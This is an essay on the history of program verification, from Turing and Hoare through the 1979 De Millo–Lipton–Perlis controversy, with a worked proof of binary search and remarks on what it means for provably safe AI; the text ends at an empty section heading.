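# The program verification controversy of the 1970s to 1990s and what it implies for provably safe AI

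## What it means to prove a program correct

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a written specification. From 1977 into the 1990s, computer scientists and philosophers disputed whether anyone can do this for real software, and whether such a proof should convince anybody. One objection, made in 1979, was that nobody has good reason to believe a proof that nobody reads. Another, made in 1988, was that no proof can establish what a physical machine will do. Both objections matter again because some researchers now propose to deploy AI systems only with a checkable proof, or a proven bound, that the system meets a safety specification.

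### Specifications

A specification states precisely what a program must do and under what conditions. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, shows why the conditions matter. Its example program takes two integers x and y and returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less". The verifier rejects the claim that less < x < more because it is false when y is zero or negative. The claim becomes provable once the programmer adds the requirement that y is greater than zero.

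That requirement is a precondition, something that must be true before the program starts. The expected result, less < x < more, is a postcondition, something that must be true when the program ends. The two work like a contract. Whoever calls the program must ensure that the precondition holds, and whoever writes it may rely on that and must ensure that the postcondition holds.

The standard notation is {P} program {Q}, where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. It goes back, with the braces in a different place, to Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). The example becomes:

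{y > 0} more := x + y; less := x − y {less < x < more}

Such a formula has two readings. Partial correctness means that if P holds at the start and the program finishes, then Q holds at the end. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. A program that loops forever is partially correct for every postcondition, because it never reaches an end at which the postcondition could be false.

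### Testing some inputs, proving something about all of them

Most programmers check a program by running it on some inputs. A failed test proves that the program is wrong, as the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer points out in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*. Passed tests show only that the program works on the inputs somebody tried. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* takes its title from a line by Edsger Dijkstra, an early advocate of program proofs. It recalls that Dijkstra allowed an exception for functions with finitely many possible inputs, because one can try every input.

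In practice, the number of possible inputs quickly becomes too large to test them all. Even a program that only multiplies two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ cases, by Meyer's count, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

A proof avoids the counting by reasoning about the program's text, with symbols standing for whatever the inputs happen to be. For a program without loops this is mostly patient bookkeeping, line by line. Loops are harder, because the number of passes depends on the input. The tool for them is the loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the loop begins a new pass. For a loop of the form "while B, do S", notes on Dafny by LEAP at Chapman list what one has to show about an invariant I:

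- I is true when the program first reaches the loop.
- Each pass preserves I. In the notation above, {I and B} S {I}.
- When the loop stops, so that B is false, I and the falsity of B together imply the postcondition.

This is mathematical induction applied to a program. If I is true at the start, and no pass can make it false, then it is true after any number of passes. The hard part is finding an I that is weak enough to stay true after every pass but strong enough to imply the postcondition at the end.

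### Binary search, in full

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array roughly the way people look up a word in a paper dictionary. It checks the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats. The program is short, but people often get it wrong. Meyer walks through four plausible versions that each fail on an array of only one or two elements. One runs forever, one misses an element that is there, one reads past the end of the array, and one returns a position that does not exist.

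The version below is slightly simplified from the one in the Viper Project's *Binary Search*, a tutorial on verifying programs in the language Go. The array a has n elements, at positions 0 to n − 1, and x is the value to look for.

```
low := 0
high := n
while low < high:
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < x:
        low := mid + 1
    else:
        high := mid
result := low
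```

**Precondition.** The array is sorted: a[j] ≤ a[k] whenever 0 ≤ j < k < n.

The **postcondition** is that the result r lies between 0 and n, every element before position r is smaller than x, and every element from position r onward is at least x.

So r is the first position of x if x occurs in a, and otherwise the position where x would belong. To find out which, the caller checks whether r < n and a[r] = x.

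**Invariant.** It has three parts, which need names:

- *Bounds*: 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n.
- *Left*: every element before position low is smaller than x.
- *Right*: every element from position high onward is at least x.

Here is what happens when the program looks for 4 in the array 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8:

| Moment | low | high | Smaller than 4 | Still open | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7 | none | 0 1 1 2 3 5 8 | none |
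| After pass 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 1 1 2 | 3 5 8 | none |
| After pass 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 1 1 2 | 3 | 5 8 |
| After pass 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 1 1 2 3 | none | 5 8 |

The result is 5. Position 5 holds the number 5, so 4 is not in the array and would go at position 5. The table shows only one test, and the proof has to cover every sorted array and every x.

**The invariant holds at the start.** With low = 0 and high = n, *Bounds* becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n ≤ n, which is true. There are no elements before position 0 or from position n onward, so *Left* and *Right* are vacuously true.

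**Each pass preserves the invariant.** Suppose the invariant holds and low < high, so the loop makes another pass. The midpoint of two different integers, rounded down, is at least the smaller and less than the larger, so low ≤ mid < high. By *Bounds*, mid is therefore a valid position in the array, and the program can safely read a[mid]. There are then two cases.

If a[mid] < x, then every element before position mid is also smaller than x, because the array is sorted. Setting low to mid + 1 therefore keeps *Left* true. *Right* still holds because it concerns only high, which has not changed. *Bounds* still holds because mid < high, so mid + 1 ≤ high.

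If a[mid] ≥ x, every element after mid is also at least x, because the array is sorted. Setting high to mid therefore keeps *Right* true. *Left* still holds because it concerns only low, and *Bounds* still holds because low ≤ mid.

**The invariant implies the postcondition when the loop ends.** The loop stops when low < high is false. *Bounds* still holds, so low ≤ high, and therefore low = high. Replacing both with r turns *Left* and *Right* into exactly the postcondition.

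The argument so far proves only partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the loop end. By *Bounds*, the distance high − low is never negative. Each pass makes it smaller, since either low rises to mid + 1, which is more than the old low, or high falls to mid, which is less than the old high. A whole number cannot shrink forever without going below zero, so the loop ends. Each pass at least halves the distance, so an array of a million elements needs at most 20 passes.

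If someone writes low := mid instead of low := mid + 1, all three parts of the invariant still hold, and so does the proof of partial correctness. But when high is one more than low, mid equals low, and if a[mid] < x the pass changes nothing. The program then runs forever even though it is partially correct, and only the proof of termination fails.

The proof relies on an unstated assumption that integers are unbounded, as they are in mathematics, so low + high is always the true sum. Dafny's integers are also unbounded, but most working programs use integers of a fixed size. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that this sum could overflow in a binary search with a published proof of correctness.

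### Proofs for people and proofs for a checker

The argument above is a proof written for people. It leaves the reader to work out why rounding down keeps mid below high, and it uses the phrase "because the array is sorted" without giving the exact instance of the precondition. A formal proof includes all such details. Every line is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines, so a program called a proof checker can check the proof mechanically. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), which people use to write formal proofs, each contain a proof checker.

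Mathematicians mostly get by without proof checkers. The course notes *Lecture 1* argue for using them on programs because proofs about programs have many more details than typical mathematical proofs, and it is easy to overlook a case. Someone who proves a program correct on paper may therefore end up worrying about mistakes in the proof instead of mistakes in the program.

Some tools automate much of the proof. With Dafny, the programmer writes the preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and a solver searches for the rest. This saves a lot of work, but when verification fails, either the program does not meet its specification or the solver failed to find a proof that it does. According to the Dafny guide, it can be difficult to tell which.

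A successful check also needs careful interpretation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and a checker establishes only the first. The manual's strictest procedure builds the proof in a sandbox, compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of its statement, and can run a second, independently written checker. Even then, the manual lists assumptions the user still has to make, including that Lean's logic is sound, that the checkers do not all share a bug, and that the statement itself contains no mistake.

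### From a wish to a working machine

A proof of correctness shows that one text, a program, satisfies another, its specification. Anyone who relies on the software also needs the specification to match what people want and the physical machine to run the program correctly.

| Link | What has to be true | How it could fail for binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to specification | The specification captures what people want | Users want the first of several equal entries, and the specification allows any of them |
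| Specification to program | The program text satisfies the specification | Someone wrote low := mid |
| Program to compiled code | The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, preserves its meaning | The compiler mistranslates the comparison |
| Compiled code to hardware | The processor carries out the instructions as its manual describes | The circuit for addition gives a wrong sum |
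| Hardware to surroundings | The world supplies the inputs and conditions that the proof assumed | Another system hands over an unsorted array |

A proof about a program's text shows that the program meets its specification. Proofs can also cover the compiler, which is itself a program, and the processor's design, which can be described mathematically. They cannot show that the specification captures what people want or that the physical processor behaves as its design says.

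At the top is the **specification gap**, the difference between what the formal specification requires and what people want. It appears even in tiny programs. The Dafny guide requires only that an absolute-value program never return a negative result, then shows that a program that always returns 0 meets this specification. The Viper Project's tutorial has a similar example with binary search. Its first contract required only that any position the program reports holds the value, and that the value is absent when the program reports "not found". The program returned the first of several equal entries, as documented, but nobody could prove that from the contract, so the tutorial had to strengthen the contract without changing the program.

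In both cases the error is easy to fix once somebody notices it. But for some software it is hard to say what the specification would be. *Lecture 1* mentions the video game Skyrim, in which players could put a bucket over a shopkeeper's head and then rob the shop. It is not obvious what written requirement this violated, and players mostly found it funny.

The **model gap** is at the other end of the chain. It is the difference between the mathematical description of a machine or its surroundings and the real thing. The unbounded integers in the proof above are a small example. Every step of the proof is correct, but it describes a machine that can add numbers of any size, which no real machine can do. A more detailed description can close that particular gap by including the size of the machine's integers, but people still have to measure and test the actual device to find out whether the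 description fits it.

The **trusted base** is everything that must be correct for a proof about a program to hold for the running system: the proof checker, the specification, the compiler, the hardware and the assumptions about the system's surroundings. If any part of it is faulty, the running system can be wrong even though the proof is intact. How much the trusted base includes depends on what one wants to trust. *Type Checking in Lean 4* distinguishes trusting a proof about a program, for which trusting the checker is enough, from trusting the compiled executable. Verifying the compiler removes its code from the trusted base, but the description of the machine instructions that the compiler's own proof relies on remains.

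## What the founders promised, 1949 to 1976

Much of the later quarrel was about whether the critics had attacked a straw man, so it matters what the early advocates of program proofs claimed. Their claims varied. In his best-known sentences, Hoare promised something close to certainty about running programs, while John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who designed the language LISP, mainly wanted people to debug proofs instead of programs.

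### Assertions, from Turing to Floyd

On 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, Alan Turing gave a short talk on how to check a large program. He compared this to checking a long addition. Someone who has only the final total must go through the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If the total of each column is also written down, the checker can take the columns one at a time. Turing wanted programmers to likewise write down assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points, so that the checker could confirm separately that each assertion leads to the next.

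In the talk, which Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?*, Turing worked through a program that computes n! by repeated addition. To show that it finishes, he named a quantity that shrinks at every step, as high − low does in binary search. The result is right only if n! is below 2⁴⁰, and Turing remarked that the proof ignored this condition. According to the Turing Archive's entry *AMT/B/8*, the printed version of the talk contained several transcription errors, which F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones corrected in 1984.

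McCarthy's contribution was a way to prove things about recursive functions, which are functions defined in terms of themselves. McCarthy worked it out in papers of the early 1960s, including *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, given at a 1962 congress. The rule, called recursion induction, says that two functions are equal if both satisfy the same recursive equation, at least wherever a computation that follows the equation finishes. McCarthy's example is the function

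g(n, s) = s if n = 0, and otherwise g(n − 1, n × s).

The expression n! × s satisfies the same equation, since it equals s when n is 0 and (n − 1)! × (n × s) otherwise. So g(n, s) = n! × s for every whole number n ≥ 0, and g(n, 1) computes the factorial. McCarthy assumed that the computation finishes, and admitted that methods for proving this were still lacking.

In 1966, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur proposed "general snapshots", statements about a program's variables that hold whenever execution reaches a given point. Hoare described the technique as informal.

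Robert Floyd made the idea formal in 1967, apparently without knowing of Turing's talk. He attached a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart. For each kind of command, he stated what one must prove to show that if the proposition on the arrow in is true, the proposition on the arrow taken out will be true too. For example, if the arrow into the test "x > 0?" carries the proposition P and the "yes" arrow out carries Q, one must prove that P and x > 0 together imply Q. This turns a proof about a program into a list of ordinary mathematical statements to prove. Floyd hoped that software would do much of the work, with the programmer supplying propositions only at the entrances and at one point in each innermost loop.

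Floyd credited the underlying ideas to Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis. Perlis later attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), written with De Millo and Lipton.

### Hoare's exact science

Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text, with an axiom or rule for each construct of a small language. The three-part argument about loop invariants in the previous section follows his rule for loops. The paper's technical content is careful and rather modest. In its first sentence, though, Hoare called computer programming "an exact science" because one can in principle deduce from a program's text all its properties and all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment".

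Later in the paper Hoare added conditions. Someone must be able to describe the user's intentions rigorously, and people must establish with mathematical certainty that the program, its compiler and the computer's hardware are correct. They can then predict the results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The main remaining risk is that parts break, and elsewhere in the paper Hoare names hardware failure as the only exception to predictions based on such proofs.

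So a critic who objected to the claim about program text was objecting to something Hoare had written, even if "in principle" softens it. Hoare also considered compilers and circuits, but he said much less about the possibility that the mathematical description of the machine or its surroundings is wrong.

Hoare did not promise quick results either. His rules gave no way to prove that a program terminates, and jumps and pointers presented "real difficulty". He thought proving programs would be hard even for very good programmers, and perhaps possible only for quite simple designs. He expected the benefits to outweigh the difficulties eventually because errors were becoming more expensive, and gave a lost spacecraft and a world war as examples of what an error might cause. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that when he left industry for a university in 1968, he expected that industry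 would not widely use the results until after he retired, which he did in 1999.

### Dijkstra's way around the size of programs

Dijkstra agreed that a proof should depend only on the program's text. But in *Structured programming* he noted that existing proofs were of rather small programs, and worried that the work of proving might well explode as programs grew "unless measures are taken".

In a 1968 paper on a "constructive approach" and later work on the formal derivation of programs, Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, rather than add the proof to a finished program. In binary search, for example, the programmer starts with the invariant from the previous section and picks initial values of low and high that make it true. The loop then has to bring low and high closer together while keeping the invariant true. If a[mid] is too small, the invariant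 still holds after low rises to mid + 1, so the programmer writes that line.

Dijkstra hoped that people would write large programs in a way that kept the proofs manageable. He was not offering a way to prove arbitrary existing large programs correct.

### McCarthy's plan to debug proofs

McCarthy wrote in the 1962 paper that it should be possible "almost to eliminate debugging". A programmer would prove that the program meets its specification, and a computer would check the proof. McCarthy thought such proofs could become easy to write because a computer can do more work checking each step than a person would put up with, so the steps can be bigger.

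McCarthy's 1985 draft *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* describes the process of debugging a proof. The programmer submits a proof to a checker. When the checker rejects it, the programmer repairs the proof, which may mean repairing the program, and tries again. McCarthy thus expected people to make mistakes in proofs, just as they do in programs. But a proof can be finished, whereas passing tests almost never establishes that a program is correct.

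This aim is more modest than Hoare's in one important way, since it covers only whether a program text satisfies a specification, not how far to trust the machine that runs it. McCarthy also conceded in *The Present State of Mathematical Theory of Computation* (1973) that verifying a program may require knowledge of the world outside the computer, although for most programs all the desired properties would be purely mathematical.

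The tone was immodest. The 1985 draft calls debugging programs "a mathematical disgrace". The plan also needed working tools, and in a 1981 draft history McCarthy admitted that neither automatic verification nor interactive computer-checked proof was yet in practical use. Meanwhile, many proofs in textbooks and journals were arguments on paper.

### Naur's text formatter

One of those arguments, which became notorious, appeared in Naur's 1969 paper *Programming by action clusters*. The paper used a small text formatter to illustrate a systematic way of writing programs. The formatter has to take a text whose words are separated by blanks or newlines and arrange it in lines. It may break a line only at a blank or newline in the text, and it must fill each line as far as possible without exceeding a maximum length. Naur published the program with an argument that it met these requirements.

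In 1971 Ralph London corrected one error in Naur's program and proved several properties of the corrected version, as an example of how proofs could make software reliable. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, defended testing against the view that only proofs were adequate. They pointed to published programs that contained errors despite their proofs, including Naur's. They found seven errors in it, from minor to serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of Meyer's 1985 paper of the same title.

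The following year Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz, in *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodology* (1976), described the main faults:

- The last word of the text never appears in the output unless a blank or a newline follows it.
- The program has no explicit provision for stopping.
- Under some conditions it prints extra line breaks and blanks at the beginning.
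- It confuses two symbols for the newline character.

The most instructive fault involves the last word. The program collects each word in a buffer and writes it out on reaching the next blank or newline. If the text is "to be or not", with nothing after the final t, the input runs out while "not" is still in the buffer, so the program never writes it. London's corrected version has the same fault. London had proved, among other things, that the words in the output appear correctly on their lines, but nobody had proved that every word of the input reaches the output. Each line of London's proof may have been valid, but the proof missed the error because London never stated that property.

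Naur's own argument has a different kind of gap. One of its assertions is that a blank or a newline preceded the first character in the buffer. When execution first reaches that point, the assertion is true only if the text begins with a blank or a newline, and the requirements do not include that condition.

The requirements were part of the trouble. They do not specify, for instance, whether two blanks in a row end one word or two. Goodenough and Gerhart rewrote them very carefully, and eventually concluded that no English version could avoid both ambiguity and excessive length. In 1985, Meyer still found problems in the rewritten text. For example, it requires the output to match the input up to the point of an error, but does not specify whether that point is the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word.

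### Errors in other published proofs

Naur's program was not an isolated case. Gerhart and Yelowitz listed 12 cases from the literature on better programming methods, though a few were points of contention rather than clear errors. They found the cases in their normal reading, not through a systematic search, so the list doesn't show how common errors were. Many came from peer-reviewed papers.

Some of the specifications were too weak. Several authors required only that a sorting program leave its array in order, not that the array keep the same elements. A program that sets every element to zero meets that specification. Gerhart had made a similar mistake in a doctoral dissertation, which proved a program for magic squares correct against a specification that a square full of zeros also meets. Gerhart explained that the missing requirement had been forgotten during a difficult proof.

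Other errors were in the programs. A textbook search in the language PL/I kept going while the position was within the table and the entry there differed from the key. In ordinary logic, the second half of that condition does not matter once the first is false, but most versions of the PL/I compiler evaluated both. A search for a missing key therefore read past the end of the table and caused an error. William Wulf's program for finding prime numbers used a number's position in a list where it needed the number itself. The number 2 was at position 0, so the program tried to cross out multiples in steps of 0 and never finished.

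Gerhart and Yelowitz thought most of the programs were well designed and most of the errors minor and easy to fix. But simple tests or working through an example by hand would have revealed several of the errors, so they recommended using both checks alongside proofs, rather than giving up on proofs. Hoare came to agree, and in 2009 called it a "basic mistake" to have set up proof in opposition to testing.

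The cases are good evidence that a proof on paper, even one that reviewers have read, can miss errors in a program short enough to fit on a page. They are weaker evidence about proofs that a machine checks. A checker would have rejected the argument for Wulf's program because it relied on a claim about positions n, 2n, 3n and so on that is false when n is 0. It would also have rejected Naur's assertion about the preceding character, unless Naur had added the missing assumption. But the PL/I search could pass any checker whose rules treat "and" as ordinary logic, and London's proof could pass because it did not cover the property that failed.

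A checker would not have caught the weak specifications either, as an example in James King's 1969 dissertation on a mechanical verifier shows. The program was supposed to set a variable J to 0 if a number is prime and to 1 if it is not. The formal specification stated what must hold if J is 0 and what must hold if J is 1, but did not require J to be 0 or 1, so a program that just sets J to 2 satisfies it. Gerhart and Yelowitz noticed that one can prove King's program correct without using its precondition, which is a sign that something is missing. They thought a person doing the proof by hand would probably have spotted this, but that it could be missed in a machine proof that nobody inspected carefully.

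They would still have liked a mechanical checker to judge proofs alongside human experts. But someone would have to establish that the checker was correct, and in 1976 they considered such a program immensely difficult to build and expensive to run.

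## The 1979 argument that unread proofs cannot be believed

In January 1977, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis told a programming languages conference in Los Angeles that program verification was bound to fail. Perlis had won the first Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. De Millo and Lipton did not yet have tenure. They submitted their paper to *Communications of the ACM*, the flagship journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, in April 1977, and the journal published a rewritten version in May 1979.

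The conference version ended with the hope that proofs of software might yet succeed if they became more like ordinary mathematics. By 1979, De Millo and colleagues had dropped most of that hope and advised programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do. The next section covers their objections about specifications, the size of real programs and how often programs change. Their best-known objection was that people cannot believe a proof that nobody has read.

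### How a theorem earns belief

De Millo and colleagues described a proof as a message. A mathematician who finds one looks for somebody to tell, sketches it on a blackboard or a napkin, and writes it up if friends find it convincing. Referees and then readers go over it. Those who believe it restate it in their own terms, look for other proofs of the theorem, generalize it, and use it in their own work.

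Gauss, for example, found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 more than fifty were known. In 1964 Paul Cohen proved a theorem of set theory using a technique called forcing, which hardly anybody understood at the time. Other logicians recast the technique in more familiar terms and found new uses for it, and by the late 1970s graduate students were learning it routinely.

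Formal proofs about programs, they argued, get none of this attention. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A proof on its own does little to make a theorem believable.
2. A theorem becomes believable because other mathematicians read, retell, generalize and reuse it.
3. They do this only for results that are simple and interesting.
4. Verifications are long, shallow and tied to a single program, so nobody will do it for them.
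5. Nothing else can do the job of these readers.
6. So verifications cannot make anyone more confident in a program.

The 1979 paper gave little evidence that verifications are so unattractive. Its only example is a short, dense statement that comes up in verifying a program for the fast Fourier transform, as the University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper* points out. The claim that nothing can replace readers was mostly implicit, and most of the later argument depends on it.

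### Errors that readers missed

De Millo and colleagues listed some embarrassing mistakes by mathematicians to show how little a proof settles on its own. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In 1945, Hans Rademacher wrongly thought he had settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the news reached *Time* magazine.

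In their most interesting case, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, calculated the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that describes a shape, and got contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced another proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. According to the 1977 version, one of the Americans was so unsettled by the experience that he gave up mathematics.

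De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. Their cases show that a published proof can be wrong and that colleagues sometimes find the mistake, but they are weak evidence that readers can be relied on. Kempe's readers believed a false proof for eleven years. In the homotopy dispute, experts who had every reason to find an error failed to find one, and the best grounds for choosing between the conflicting results were that one had two proofs and the other had one.

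In November 1979, the journal printed eleven letters under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. By my count, nine broadly sided with the paper. The longest opposing letter came from W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, who answered the paper in 17 numbered points.

Maurer replied to the list of embarrassments that such errors survive because mathematicians do not check their proofs by computer. They put together loose arguments and hope that these withstand their colleagues' scrutiny. Maurer wanted formal logic to come last, once people understand the theorem and its proof informally, and not to replace that earlier stage. A checker would have stopped Kempe's proof at the faulty step, though somebody would first have had to write the proof out in full detail.

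The other critical letter came from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who believed that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or does not, and that "a general election" should not decide whether it is correct. His objection only partly answers De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who were asking when people have good reason to believe a theorem, not what makes it true. They accepted that someone who believes a theorem believes that a formal proof of it exists in principle.

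Lamport's real target was the ACM, whose rules for publishing algorithms also appeared in the May 1979 issue. The rules covered indentation and comments but did not require any argument that the algorithm worked. Lamport wanted authors to convince their readers, as mathematicians do. In a later note on *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complained that the journal had printed this plea as a rebuttal. Lamport thought the 1979 paper made some excellent observations, but objected that it contrasted a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only the most naive advocates held, though Lamport added that there were, unfortunately, quite a few of them.

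### Whether anyone reads verifications

Dijkstra had already attacked the 1977 version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He agreed that mathematicians need to communicate their proofs and that long formal proofs are unconvincing. But he denied that proofs about programs go unread, saying that researchers in the field exchanged them all the time. In his view, the 1977 version reached the opposite conclusion only by describing all such proofs as long, ugly and boring. He also said that everyone knew of cases in which a proof had dramatically increased confidence in a piece of software, but he did not name any.

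De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had joked that anyone who ran into the hall to announce a verification would become a social pariah. Maurer answered with a story about a colleague who could not work out why a certain eleven-line sorting program always finishes. The program compares neighbouring numbers in a list of 100, swaps them if they are out of order, and usually steps back one place after a swap. The variable I, which tracks its position in the list, therefore goes both up and down, so the value of I alone cannot show that the program is getting closer to finishing.

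Maurer left, was about a mile down the interstate when the answer came, and rushed back to tell the colleague. The trick is to count U, the number of all pairs in the list that are out of order, whether or not they are neighbours. The quantity 2U − I + 99 then falls on every pass:

| What happens | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap at the first position | −1 | +1 | −3 |
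| Swap anywhere else | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Since I is at most 99 whenever the program makes a comparison, the quantity is never negative, and the program must stop. The argument has the same form as the one about high − low in binary search.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that Maurer's story supported their own argument, because the program was short, clean and interesting. They asked whether he would think as hard about a report writer buried in somebody's accounting software. They also accused both Maurer and Lamport of failing to distinguish algorithms from programs. The accusation was unfair to Lamport, whose letter has a footnote distinguishing the two and urging the ACM to do the same, but it is a good answer to Maurer's story. Ideas about algorithms spread because people can use them elsewhere, and much commercial code contains no ideas that people can reuse.

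Maurer also conceded that nobody can really read a formal verification, and said the same of any completely formal proof in mathematics. The two sides still disagreed about whether people could have good reason to trust a proof that a machine had checked but nobody could really read.

### The verifier that nobody watches

De Millo and colleagues considered whether a machine could read the proofs instead. They thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, and noted that even Ralph London, who favoured verification, doubted that anyone could build an "out-to-lunch" system that worked reliably without supervision. They then imagined that such a system existed. A programmer submits a 300-line program, returns several hours later, and finds a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the verification, so the programmer can only take it on faith.

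De Millo, Lipton and Perlis feared that faith in verification would be dangerous, because people who think a system cannot fail stop preparing for failure. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. In any case, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected a verifier's output for a large program always to be "NOT VERIFIED", because every large program contains mistakes.

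Maurer thought this scenario was wrong in most of its details. A verifier need not be fully automatic, because the programmer can supply much of the information it needs. It would take about as long as a compiler and, like a compiler, would reject the first attempts. It would not have to print the 20,000 lines, and it would report the assumptions and results it had verified, not just a single word. On this view, a rejection is a normal step in the work, as it was in McCarthy's plan to debug proofs.

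Maurer answered the complaint that nobody would ever read a verifier's output by comparing verifiers to compilers. People once translated programs into machine instructions by hand, but compilers now do this, and programmers trust them without reading what they produce. Maurer hoped programmers would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) took up the comparison in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, and recalled that when Grace Hopper had a working compiler in 1952, nobody would use it.

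The comparison shows that people can have good reason to trust a text they have not read, if they trust the tool that produced it. But compiler mistakes are easier to notice, because the compiled program may visibly misbehave and users complain, while a verifier's wrong approval may have no visible effect for years. In another of the 1979 letters, Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia raised a related problem, asking why anybody should believe a verifier that is run on its own code and reports "Verified".

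De Millo and Lipton later put their claim more narrowly. Vardi's *More Debate, Please!* (January 2010) called the 1979 article "rather misguided" in hindsight. The two surviving authors replied in *Too Much Debate?* that they had predicted the failure of "human-written proofs of real systems". The 1979 abstract, however, was about formal verifications "no matter how obtained". Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) describes a public discussion with both men. One conclusion of the discussion was that help from computers was the only hope for proofs of correctness, though it would be hard to scale up.

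### How long a formal proof has to be

De Millo and colleagues also argued from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer had proved that in some very simple mathematical theories, it is extraordinarily hard to determine whether a statement is true. Meyer illustrated this with a computer that could do so for any formula in one such theory up to about a thousand bits long. Even with components the size of a proton, it would fill the observable universe. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis took this as evidence that formal proofs are impossibly long, and saw no reason to expect proofs about programs to be shorter.

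Meyer's computer has to decide whether formulas are true without being given a proof, which is much harder than checking a supplied proof. Trying every possible 1,000-bit proof would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, far more than a computer the size of the universe could make, yet each proof would fit on two lines of text. So the size of the computer does not by itself show that the proofs are long.

However, some short statements have enormously long proofs. Asperti and colleagues note that the length of a statement sets no upper bound on the length of its shortest proof. More exactly, no computable function gives such a bound in any logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If one did, a computer could decide whether any given statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length, and logicians have shown that no computer can do this.

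But this result is about the worst case. For any computable bound, there is some statement whose shortest proof exceeds it. The argument against verification depends on a different claim, that the statements people want to prove about their programs have very long proofs, and the proof for binary search took only a paragraph. Maurer compared the mistake of inferring the second claim from the first to an old one about the halting problem. No method can decide for every program whether it halts, but it does not follow that nobody can prove that a particular program halts.

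Dijkstra said more bluntly that most mathematical theories contain simple statements that nobody can prove, "but who cares?" Mathematicians look for theorems with short proofs, and the paper gave no reason to think that theorems about programs lack short proofs. There is also some reason to expect them to have short proofs, because people usually write a program with an idea of why it should work, and a proof can follow that idea. If the only justification were astronomically long, the programmer could hardly have had it in mind.

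The paper's other evidence about length was an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis, and that a proof from first principles would be almost inconceivably long. Maurer replied that a formal proof can use known theorems, just as an ordinary one does, so it doesn't have to start from first principles. This can make a proof far shorter. Suppose a proof has 30 lemmas, and each after the first uses the one before it twice. The proof then has 30 short parts, but writing it without lemmas would mean repeating the proof of the first one 2²⁹ times, or more than 500 million.

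Asperti and colleagues explain why a checker never has to expand a proof in this way. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had suggested that a specification is like a theorem and a program is like its proof, and used this against people who likened the program to the theorem. Logicians already had a precise version of their comparison, the Curry–Howard correspondence, which William Howard had circulated in a draft in 1969. A type, which in everyday programming is a label such as "integer", plays the part of the theorem. For example, a program has the type

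∀x : A. {y : B | R(x, y)}

only if for every input x of type A it returns a y of type B such that the relation R(x, y) holds. R can be a full specification, so checking the program's type amounts to checking a proof that it is correct. A compiler can check types without running the program, and a proof checker can similarly check each lemma once without unfolding it everywhere.

The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its informal counterpart is called the de Bruijn factor, after N. G. de Bruijn, who asked how much longer formal proofs are in connection with his proof language Automath (Paulson, 2016, *Talk on Formal Verification*). In 1979 Maurer put it at perhaps ten to a hundred, as long as the proof can use known results. In one early example, a short paragraph of algebra became 63 formal steps. By 2009, according to Asperti and colleagues, people had written formal proofs of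 the four-colour theorem and two other major theorems in roughly 30,000 to 75,000 lines each.

A computer could check proofs of this length even if a person could not read them. Maurer estimated that a machine of the time could check all 1,907 pages of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* in under two hours, at 35 lines a page and a tenth of a second a line. At that speed, the 20,000-line verification would take about 33 minutes. Writing formal proofs took much longer. Even in 2009, Asperti and colleagues cited an estimate of a week's work for each page of textbook mathematics.

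### What a small checker can replace

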